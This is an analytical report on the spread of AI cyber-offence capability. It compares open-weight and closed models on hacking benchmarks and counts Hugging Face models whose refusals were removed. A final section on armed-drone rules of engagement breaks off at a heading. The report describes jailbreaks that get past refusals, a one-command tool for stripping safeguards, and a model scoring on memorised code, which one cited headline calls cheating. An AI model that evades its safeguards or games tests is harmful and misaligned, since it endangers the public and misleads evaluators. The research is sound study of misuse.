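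### What the models' safeguards allowed

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a common jailbreak made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better on requests of this kind. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks, each up to 300 messages long. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, although less often than other Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks.

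These findings are less contradictory than they look. GLM-5.2 had learned to refuse people who said they meant harm, but a defender may also request an exploit to check a repair, so a criminal only has to leave out the motive. Kimi K3's safeguards similarly did not stop it from attempting exploits or the network attack. Both models were tested with their refusals in place, but the laboratory tests of tampering showed that anyone with the weights can remove those refusals.

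CAISI switched off the filters around the American models when it measured their hacking skill, so the official comparisons don't measure what an ordinary customer can obtain. A criminal who uses the public versions has to get past the filters and may also lose the account. An open-weight model several months behind could already be more useful to that criminal than any other available model.

### How far followers are behind

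AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. For each open-weight model, AISI identified the earlier closed model it matched and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the longer network attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

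CAISI reached a similar result by another method. It assumes that model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the test results. On its published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91 per cent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

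Two groups using different methods agree on about four months for short tasks, while AISI's figure of nearly seven months comes from fewer tests. The gap has probably narrowed since 2025, but the size of the change is uncertain because a few models determine each estimate. Distillation may be one cause of the narrowing. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

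The open-weight models were cheaper too. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model was much weaker at this test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

Both estimates were based on models that predate Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the estimates could not be used to predict whether followers would match April's big jumps, but the next Chinese model soon provided some evidence.

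### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it could enforce that rule only on its own service, not on downloaded copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary precautions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

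According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the CyberGym test, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. The CyberGym result is weak evidence of how the two models compare, because Epoch AI had already judged the test too easy to distinguish between the best models.

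Outside tests broadly confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers also tested it and found that it came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). The followers therefore took about five months to get this close in exploit building, which is within AISI's range despite the size of the April jump.

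Open-weight models were further behind in attacks with many stages. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the firm's strongest result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of perhaps eight months on this kind of task. Mythos Preview had earlier completed 29.2 per cent of its runs on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3's three out of thirteen is 23 per cent, but that figure counts a scenario as solved after a single success, so the true gap is probably wider than six points. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also says that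 the model still trails the leaders.

Irregular also found a problem with tests of vulnerability discovery. It had planted flaws in open-source code, and in about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code memorised in training. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this does not necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models.

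GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains from the contrast, but Irregular also found the safeguards weak. A two-week delay gave defenders little extra time, and whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the model's refusals evidently did not prevent misuse.

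### Whether defenders used the time

Defenders had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and they used that time to find vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 in critical software, and Epoch AI measured a rise in recorded vulnerabilities that began in the same month as the programme. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it.

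Publishing the patch can temporarily increase the risk of attack, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was and attack people who have not updated. This used to require scarce expertise. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it produced 8 complete exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. An attacker must still find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but building the exploit now takes far less skill, which leaves organisations that are slow to update with less protection.

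The head start therefore helped those who installed updates quickly and may have harmed those who did not. A fair measure of its benefit would count only flaws that users had patched before attackers obtained comparable models, and no one has published such a count. It would also help to know whether Glasswing's participants suffered fewer break-ins that autumn than similar organisations without access.

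On 22 June leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models would dramatically increase cyber threats within months. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

#### The October vulnerabilities

In late October 2026, people began talking about "Black October" after a rush of announcements about critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft.

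There is no public evidence that attackers used GLM-5.3, which had been available for about two months, or any other open-weight model in these incidents. Announcements can surge because defenders are finding and fixing more flaws, because attackers are exploiting more of them, or both. The reports of strain suggest that the summer's preparations had left a lot of work unfinished.

The timing was awkward for Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He thought a leak would have caused more incidents, but would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger.

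In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain their software, and gives more credit to people who predicted instability. The original criticism was of stronger language, such as podcaster Rob Wiblin's warning that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, and notes that the chaos had so far mainly affected companies that run large digital products.

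By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with help from Mythos Preview. If little harm followed, the danger may always have been modest, or the repairs may have prevented more. Lambert's comparison cannot separate these explanations, because a leak in April would have exposed software that had not yet been repaired. The reconsideration does not fully address this weakness in the original argument. Two months is also a short time to judge, because break-ins can go unnoticed and investigators seldom learn which tools the attacker used.

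Lambert is more convincing about the gap between an exploit and actual harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. Lambert concedes that this isn't very hard, but it is another step at which an attack can fail.

### Open models for defenders

The properties that make open-weight models hard to control also make them useful for defence. An organisation can run one on its own computers without sending confidential code or details of a break-in to an AI company, adapt it to its systems, and keep using it for as long as it likes. AISI lists these benefits alongside the risks. Being able to keep using a model mattered in June, when Anthropic's models were withdrawn. Defenders who had built their work around Mythos 5 lost access to it for almost three weeks,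 while those using GLM-5.2 could carry on.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small defenders need open tools. Vetting favours large and well-known organisations, so a town hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may never get access to a restricted model. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of its kind that many of these defenders could use freely, but criminals got it at the same time. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web, although people disagree about how much that example proves.

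Criminals value the same privacy and reliability. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercrime involves many ordinary tasks, from breaking in to extending access across a victim's network, and is not held up by one difficult task such as writing an exploit. A privately run model could help with all the ordinary tasks. If Saxe is right, restricting the best model limits crime less than its lead suggests, because a less capable model only has to be good enough for routine work that no supplier can see.

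Whether attackers or defenders gain more will probably depend on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws a model finds. A large technology company may be able to repair its own service within hours, but a hospital with old equipment may have to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch, then find a time when it can safely switch the machine off.

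## Counts of AI models in circulation with safeguards removed

Laboratory tests have shown that removing an open-weight model's refusals is usually easy, but they do not measure how many people publish altered models. Several researchers have tried to find out by counting such models on Hugging Face. The makers usually advertise them as "uncensored", so a simple search finds many of them.

### What each count includes

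The studies count repositories, the folders in which accounts publish a model's files. One model may appear in many repositories. For example, people often store a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary laptop, then publish the smaller version in a new repository.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied altered models as a tool of cybercrime. They gathered 17,104 candidates from Hugging Face up to 1 July 2025, mostly by searching for terms associated with uncensored models. They then mapped which models and datasets each candidate came from, and trained a classifier that relied partly on these links. For instance, a model fine-tuned on examples with all the refusals deleted probably lacked safeguards, even if its description did not mention this. The classifier labelled 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored. But the study's definition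 covers any model without proper safeguards, including original models that never had any.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used keywords in names, tags and descriptions to identify 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. One of the keywords was "roleplay", which can also describe a model with its safeguards intact.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched for 55 terms, collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. That left 12,360 repositories, of which 3,471 held original altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies. The rest held harmful training datasets or merged models, which blend the weights of several others. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement.

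The most recent figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. It reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026.

| Count | Models up to | Method | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Search, then inference from related models and datasets | 11,598 |
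| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026, from January 2024 | Search, then sorting by GPT-5 | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Tags | More than 6,500 |

Each study counted something different, so the number of altered models probably did not fall by a quarter in the summer of 2025, recover by March and then nearly halve, as the totals would suggest if read as a trend. Adding the totals would be a worse mistake, because all four counts cover the same site and one popular repository could appear in every one of them. The same account tops the lists of both Sokhansanj and 10a Labs.

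There are also far fewer distinct altered models than repositories. Compressed versions make up 74.5 per cent of the repositories that Lin and colleagues found, which leaves about 2,950 others. That is fairly close to the 3,471 originals in the later count, although the two studies use different definitions. A reasonable estimate is therefore that Hugging Face had a few thousand distinct altered models by early 2026, excluding private copies and models whose makers did not advertise the change.

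### How output rose

Until November 2025, editing a model's weights to remove its refusals required some understanding of its internal workings. That month, a free tool made it possible with a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

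The tool explains much of this rise, but probably not all of it. It accounted for about 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the later period, people made about 180 models a month with the tool and 155 without it, and even the 155 is well above the earlier average. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of all originals carried no sign of how they were altered.

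A 22-month average also does not show any growth within those months. Lin and colleagues, whose count included copies, found that monthly additions grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in mid-2025 and suggested that this was because developers were releasing fewer notable new models for people to alter.

Which models people alter depends largely on which ones developers release. Models built on Chinese originals made up 1 per cent of new repositories of altered models in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs attributes the change to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to any preference for Chinese ones. Some of the most prolific producers, however, work mainly on Western models.

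### What the altered models will do

A model may still refuse unsafe requests even if its repository's name suggests otherwise. To check, Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied, at least in part, with an average of 80.0 per cent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unaltered ones. On harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent.

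One of the five unaltered models, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, complied with 39 per cent of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14 per cent. A single distilled model proves little, but the result fits the concern that distillation can produce models with weak refusals.

The 80 per cent figure comes from 20 models, chiefly the largest and newest from each family. All of them already looked altered, so the figure does not describe all 8,608 repositories. Some of the prompts also tested compliance with Chinese rules, including a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would call unsafe. In a separate test of 84 uncensored models, Lin and colleagues found that 69 per cent of replies to harmful prompts contained no refusal, compared with 23 per cent for 22 models with safeguards. They also found that compressing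 an altered model made little difference to how readily it complied.

Most altered models are small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection is about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home graphics card. Larger models contain more information about dangerous subjects, so a typical altered model is much less of a threat than the most capable ones, but a count weights them equally. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face in November 2026, and a few of those could pose more of a threat than a thousand small models.

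### Downloads and users

Hugging Face publishes a download total for most repositories, but not the number of people who downloaded from them. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts, while a website operator can download it once and serve thousands of customers. The totals also leave out copies from other sites, and Sokhansanj could not get a figure for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

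How a study defines an altered model affects its download total even more than its count of models. Sokhansanj recorded a total of 43.1 million downloads. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. Their most downloaded model, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter model, which was released without safeguards. Seven of their top ten are original releases from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI, and those seven account for about 40 per cent of the implied total. The larger figure is therefore a poor measure of demand for models that somebody has altered.

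A few accounts supply most of the downloads. The top five served 60.6 per cent of those that Sokhansanj tracked, and the top 20 served 85.8 per cent. (The study's abstract credits the 60 per cent to the top 5 *per cent* of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, and 10a Labs repeats the mistake.)

It is less clear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5 per cent of repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads. The download figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj treated any repository without a compression label as uncompressed. One account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies, served 21.5 per cent of downloads.

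#### The missing denominator

Nobody has counted the people who run open-weight models with the safeguards intact. The closest comparison uses downloads. One unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million when all the repositories in Sokhansanj's study together had 43.1 million. Since many other unaltered models are also popular, altered models probably account for a small share of all downloads. But altered models' share of users might be quite different, because companies that repeatedly download a standard model for automated jobs could inflate its total.

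A model's refusals can stop careless or impulsive requests only from people who keep the original version, so the share of users who do so matters. Download totals cannot measure that share. Anonymous usage figures from the programs people use to run models at home would help, as would a survey asking users which model they chose and why.

### Why deleting a model seldom removes it

When Hugging Face deletes a repository, anyone who has downloaded the files still has them and can upload them again. Often this is unnecessary because other accounts have already published copies. The originals in the 10a Labs count have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, and some of the largest redistributors make such copies on request. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models in their study on at least one of five other hosting sites, mostly on two of those sites.

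The number of copies per original varies widely around the average. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the other originals average fewer than two. As an illustration, suppose a site has a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting each altered repository, independently of the others. An original and its two copies would all be deleted about 73 per cent of the time, but an original and its nine copies only 35 per cent. The site could find more copies by searching for the deleted model's name, which copies often keep.

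Copying is also concentrated, so a hosting site has more power than the number of producers suggests. Three accounts published 52 per cent of all the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that the account's models persist in copies elsewhere, but does not say how many, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. Comparing downloads of the same models before and after the account disappeared would be a fairly good test of whether removal reduces access.

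Image models show more clearly how deleted files can return. The hosting site Civitai changed its rules in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced some of them to new uploads on Hugging Face. If the 5,000 in the headline all came from Civitai, they were at most a tenth of what it had deleted. Others may have reappeared elsewhere, but keeping even half of such models out of easy reach would prevent some abuse.

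### Hugging Face's rules and practice

Hugging Face does not ban every model that lacks refusals. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces part of the site's policy from May 2026, which bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The site also tells uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others use their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It may delete content and suspend accounts.

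Much depends on the word "designed", because a model that answers everything can write malicious code even though its maker may have wanted it to discuss medicine or write fiction. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, particularly over what users see and how the site's content represents people. Consent helps in judging a fake nude, but it offers little guidance on a hacking model, whose eventual victims neither use the site nor appear on it.

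Hugging Face introduced a button that lets users flag a model, and Lin and colleagues say that its moderators depended on these reports instead of searching for altered models themselves. About 16.5 per cent of the models the researchers counted carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which warns visitors but leaves the model available.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had openly marketed it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another altered GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts offered models for the same purpose, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose maker described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in testing. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one such model and left others, so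 it is hard to tell whether it was applying a rule or responding to a complaint.

Enforcement also looks weak where the consent principle applies most clearly. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation.

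### Applications and criminal services

Public software projects are better evidence of use than downloads, because a developer has at least written something around the model. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. Of these, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and 16 per cent were document-processing software. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

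That growth began months before the tool that removes safeguards with a single command appeared. It came as a program that makes models easy to install at home was spreading, which suggests that developers were responding more to convenience than to the number of altered models available.

The study, which had used GPT-5 to sort the models, classed 411 of the projects, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It classed none as harmless, although a program that summarises documents on a home computer seems harmless. Lin and colleagues got a very different result when two security professionals reviewed GitHub projects by hand. They found 229 that used models from their count, judged most to be benign, and classed 14, or about 6 per cent, as malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling rather than hacking.

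These studies use "malicious" broadly. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 commercial websites ran on models from their count, and classed 43 of the sites as malicious. Of those 43, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering more than one service. Erotic fiction between adults is legal in many countries and belongs in a different category from ransomware. The study's abstract mentions "hundreds of malicious applications", but the researchers classed a total of 57 websites and GitHub projects as malicious.

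One service with more than 14,000 active users reportedly offered role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. It had rules against such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users evaded the rules by describing an adult playing a child. The service sold access to GPT-4 as well as altered models, and 71 per cent of the 52 websites also offered a closed model or one with safeguards.

The same team searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved models from its count. Twenty advertised applications for purposes such as writing malicious code, and the others gave instructions or advice on building a private equivalent. The listings are direct evidence of criminal interest, but the number is small, and criminals also trade in private channels that the researchers could not search. Sellers also exaggerate, and an advertisement for a hacking assistant does not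 show that it works or that anyone used it in an attack.

Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers used an altered model to write basic malware, then had a more capable model with its safeguards in place improve it. A criminal could therefore use a weak altered model for the step that a better model would refuse. None of the three main counts links an actual crime to a particular altered model.

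### The case for models without refusals

People who make altered models generally think users should decide what a model refuses. The developer of one removal tool, who calls safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, people running a program on their own computers should not need a company's approval for each question. The argument has some force when a refusal mainly protects a government, as with the poem about Taiwan, but less when the answer would help the user hurt someone else.

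Some professionals have more practical reasons to use models without safeguards. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, a sales page for one hosted service, lists security testers, content moderators, AI researchers and defence contractors as customers. A moderator, for example, may need many abusive messages to train a filter. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, 390 have descriptions advertising medical advice or anatomy, which suggests other demand but does not show that the medical answers are good.

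The sales page also offers audit logs and rules that customers set for themselves. In effect, the seller replaces a built-in safeguard with ones the customer controls. That could work well in a company with a careful security department, but it won't stop a customer who intends harm unless the seller also vets buyers and cuts off abusers.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but objects to making the modified models available to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how safeguard removal works, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

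Sokhansanj suggests reducing demand for models without safeguards by letting people adjust a model to their own values. A crime novelist could then allow violence in fiction and keep the refusals about real weapons, instead of switching to a model with no refusals. Nobody knows how many users of altered models would accept that compromise, because the counts cover what people publish and download but not their reasons.

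## Armed drones: precision, rules of use and export records

The main safeguard on an armed drone is the set of rules for when a crew may fire. These rules are separate from the aircraft, whereas the safeguards that people remove from AI models come with the product. The first governments to use armed drones said the drones reduced the danger to civilians. Now that more than fifty states have them, it matters how much of any such benefit comes from the aircraft, which every buyer gets, and how much comes from the rules the first users wrote for themselves.

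### The humanitarian case

The armed drones discussed here are medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. They are much larger than the consumer drones that DJI sold with flight limits. A crew on the ground flies them, and they return to base after firing their weapons, unlike the one-way drones used in Ukraine, which explode on impact.

Supporters argue that a government might kill fewer civilians by attacking a target with an armed drone than by shelling a village or sending in troops. A drone can circle for hours, so its crew can learn who is in a building and wait for bystanders to leave. The crew is in no danger, so it doesn't have to fire early to protect itself. A drone's missile is also small compared with most bombs that jets drop. According to Inkstick, the United States, Britain and Israel, almost the only users until 2015,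 all claimed that precise strikes kept civilian deaths low.

Some early figures suggested that drone strikes killed few civilians. The Long War Journal's *The debate over civilian casualties from drone strikes continues* (2010) describes a Jamestown Foundation study of American strikes in Pakistan, which could clearly identify only 68 of the dead, or 4.95 per cent, as civilians. However, that count leaves out anyone whose status is doubtful. Later data from the same campaign put the civilian share at about 27 per cent up to July 2011, using the midpoint between high and low estimates.

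Leaders can be tempted to strike more often when a weapon is safer per strike. Barack Obama's administration authorised strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of its predecessor. Obama thought drones had probably caused less collateral damage than the alternatives, but later said the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

### The near-certainty rule in Pakistan

In May 2013 Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed "near certainty" that they had identified the target correctly and that the strike would kill no civilians. The previous standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed some civilian deaths. It had also allowed "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behaviour looked like that of militants, who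 could include young men doing jumping jacks at a suspected training camp.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tried to measure the effect of the change. They describe an approval process in which analysts assess the target, an intelligence officer presents the case to a commander, software estimates the likely damage to bystanders, and a lawyer reviews the strike. The near-certainty rule made officials apply several of these checks more strictly. These checks are all user-held safeguards, and the aircraft does not need them to fly.

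The team used records of strikes in Pakistan that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, compiled from news coverage and official statements. The study compares the periods before and after July 2011 because officials told the researchers that the stricter standard had reached the people running the strikes well before the speech.

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
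| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Monthly civilian deaths fell sharply on every estimate, from 7.7 to 0.6 on the lowest and from 16.1 to 2.8 on the highest. At the old rate of 2.3 deaths per strike, 3.2 strikes a month would have killed about seven civilians, so a little under half of the fall came from fewer strikes and the rest from fewer civilian deaths per strike.

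#### Separating the rule from the trend

Deaths might have been falling anyway, so Raman and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. It fits a trend line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff:

deaths in a month = α + β × (0 before the cutoff, 1 after it) + trend + chance variation

Here α is a constant, and β is the sudden change that the trend does not explain. The team estimated a drop of about 12.6 civilian deaths a month using 22 months on each side of July 2011, and 8.5 using four years on each side. The corresponding drops per strike were 2.2 and 1.1 deaths. The team found no similar sudden change in the number of strikes, in militant deaths or in the weather, which is some evidence that the change was specific to civilians.

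The statistical support is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In the strictest version of the study's test, the probability of such a large change occurring by chance was between 7 and 23 per cent, depending on the measure, so none of the results passes the usual 5 per cent threshold. When the researchers looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals, they found a difference in averages but no clear jump.

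The choice of date is also a problem. The team based the date partly on interviews with officials who had run the policy, and partly on a program that searched the casualty data for the point where the trend changed most. Choosing a date because deaths fell then, and using it to measure the fall, tends to exaggerate both the drop and one's confidence in it. A dated official document would be far better evidence of when the rule took effect.

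Other things changed around the same time. War on the Rocks describes a large expansion of American surveillance, with more Reapers, analysts and linguists, which helped crews find and identify the right people. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous militants may already have been dead and that the survivors may have changed their habits. They regard better technology as secondary, because a crew with excellent cameras can still kill bystanders if its rules permit it. War on the Rocks cites a 2011 strike in Datta Khel, where a drone fired two missiles at a tribal council and their accuracy did not protect the people there.

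#### The estimate of 320 deaths averted

To estimate how many lives the rule saved, the team simulated a death toll for each strike after July 2011 by drawing at random from the tolls of strikes Obama had authorised under the old standard. It repeated this 5,000 times and got an average of 2.8 civilian deaths per strike. It then subtracted the deaths that actually occurred and estimated that the rule had averted 320 civilian deaths.

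The estimate of 320 lives saved assumes that without the rule, strikes would have stayed as deadly as they were in Obama's first years. It therefore credits the rule with every improvement after July 2011, including better cameras and intelligence. The estimate is also hard to reproduce. At 2.8 deaths each, the 167 later strikes would have killed about 468 people, which is 378 more than the 90 deaths recorded. The mismatch may be partly because the study gives two totals for the number of strikes, 351 in the text and 430 in its table. It is plausible that the rule saved a few hundred lives, but 320 is too exact a figure.

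The rule may not have applied fully in Pakistan either. Reprieve, a human rights group, cites media reports from 2015 that Obama secretly let signature strikes continue there after 2013. Even so, according to the journalist Bennett-Jones, the Bureau recorded zero to six civilian deaths in the 42 strikes that followed the speech, compared with 416 to 953 in the 371 strikes before it.

How much of the improvement the rule caused will probably remain uncertain. But the United States was already flying precise drones when it killed more than 600 civilians in Pakistan, so precision alone was not enough to prevent civilian deaths. Other countries can adopt similar checks if they have the institutions and want to. Raman and colleagues cite France's strikes in Mali as an example of close oversight.

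Restraint puts an army's own soldiers at greater risk, though. When the American general Stanley McChrystal created an award for "courageous restraint" in Afghanistan, more civilians survived but more American soldiers were killed or wounded, and the initiative soon failed. An army fighting for its government's survival may be even less willing to accept that risk.

### Terrorism and displacement

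Drones could also protect civilians by weakening the groups that attack them. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied the eighteen countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. One of their methods compares the change in terrorism after a country obtained drones with the change elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. They found that drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism.

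This broadens the evidence well beyond Pakistan, the focus of most earlier research. It fits the conclusion of CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that the strikes there harmed civilians while also undermining al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. But governments often buy drones as part of a larger campaign, with new troops or foreign help, so the drones' effect is hard to isolate. The data also end before Turkey armed most of its customers. And a fall in terrorism is not a measure of how many civilians the strikes killed.

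A strike can harm civilians without killing any. In *Hidden Costs of Precision*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Aidan Milliff and three colleagues describe their study of 74 American strikes in populated parts of Yemen between January 2010 and October 2012. They used more than 12 billion mobile-phone records, covering nearly half of Yemeni adults, to compare people's movements and calls just before and after each strike. Because civilians could not predict the strikes, a sudden change was very probably a reaction to them.

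About 5 per cent of the people near a strike, or 4,500 in the data, left the area within a day. More than a fifth of those were still away thirty days later. Strikes that killed civilians drove more people out, but people also left after strikes that killed no civilians. After a strike near the town of Ja'ar in March 2012, which reportedly killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and no civilians, roughly one person in twenty left.

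The team compared this with five other attacks in Yemen, including a bombing of the presidential palace, and found that an average of 1.7 per cent of people left after those attacks. It suspects that people fear an unseen weapon that can return without warning. Five events are a small comparison group, and none was a crewed air raid or an artillery bombardment, which a government might use instead of a drone strike. The records also leave out 34 strikes in districts without phone towers. Still, under a rule that counts only deaths, the Ja'ar strike would be treated as if it had harmed no civilians.

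### Who has armed drones now

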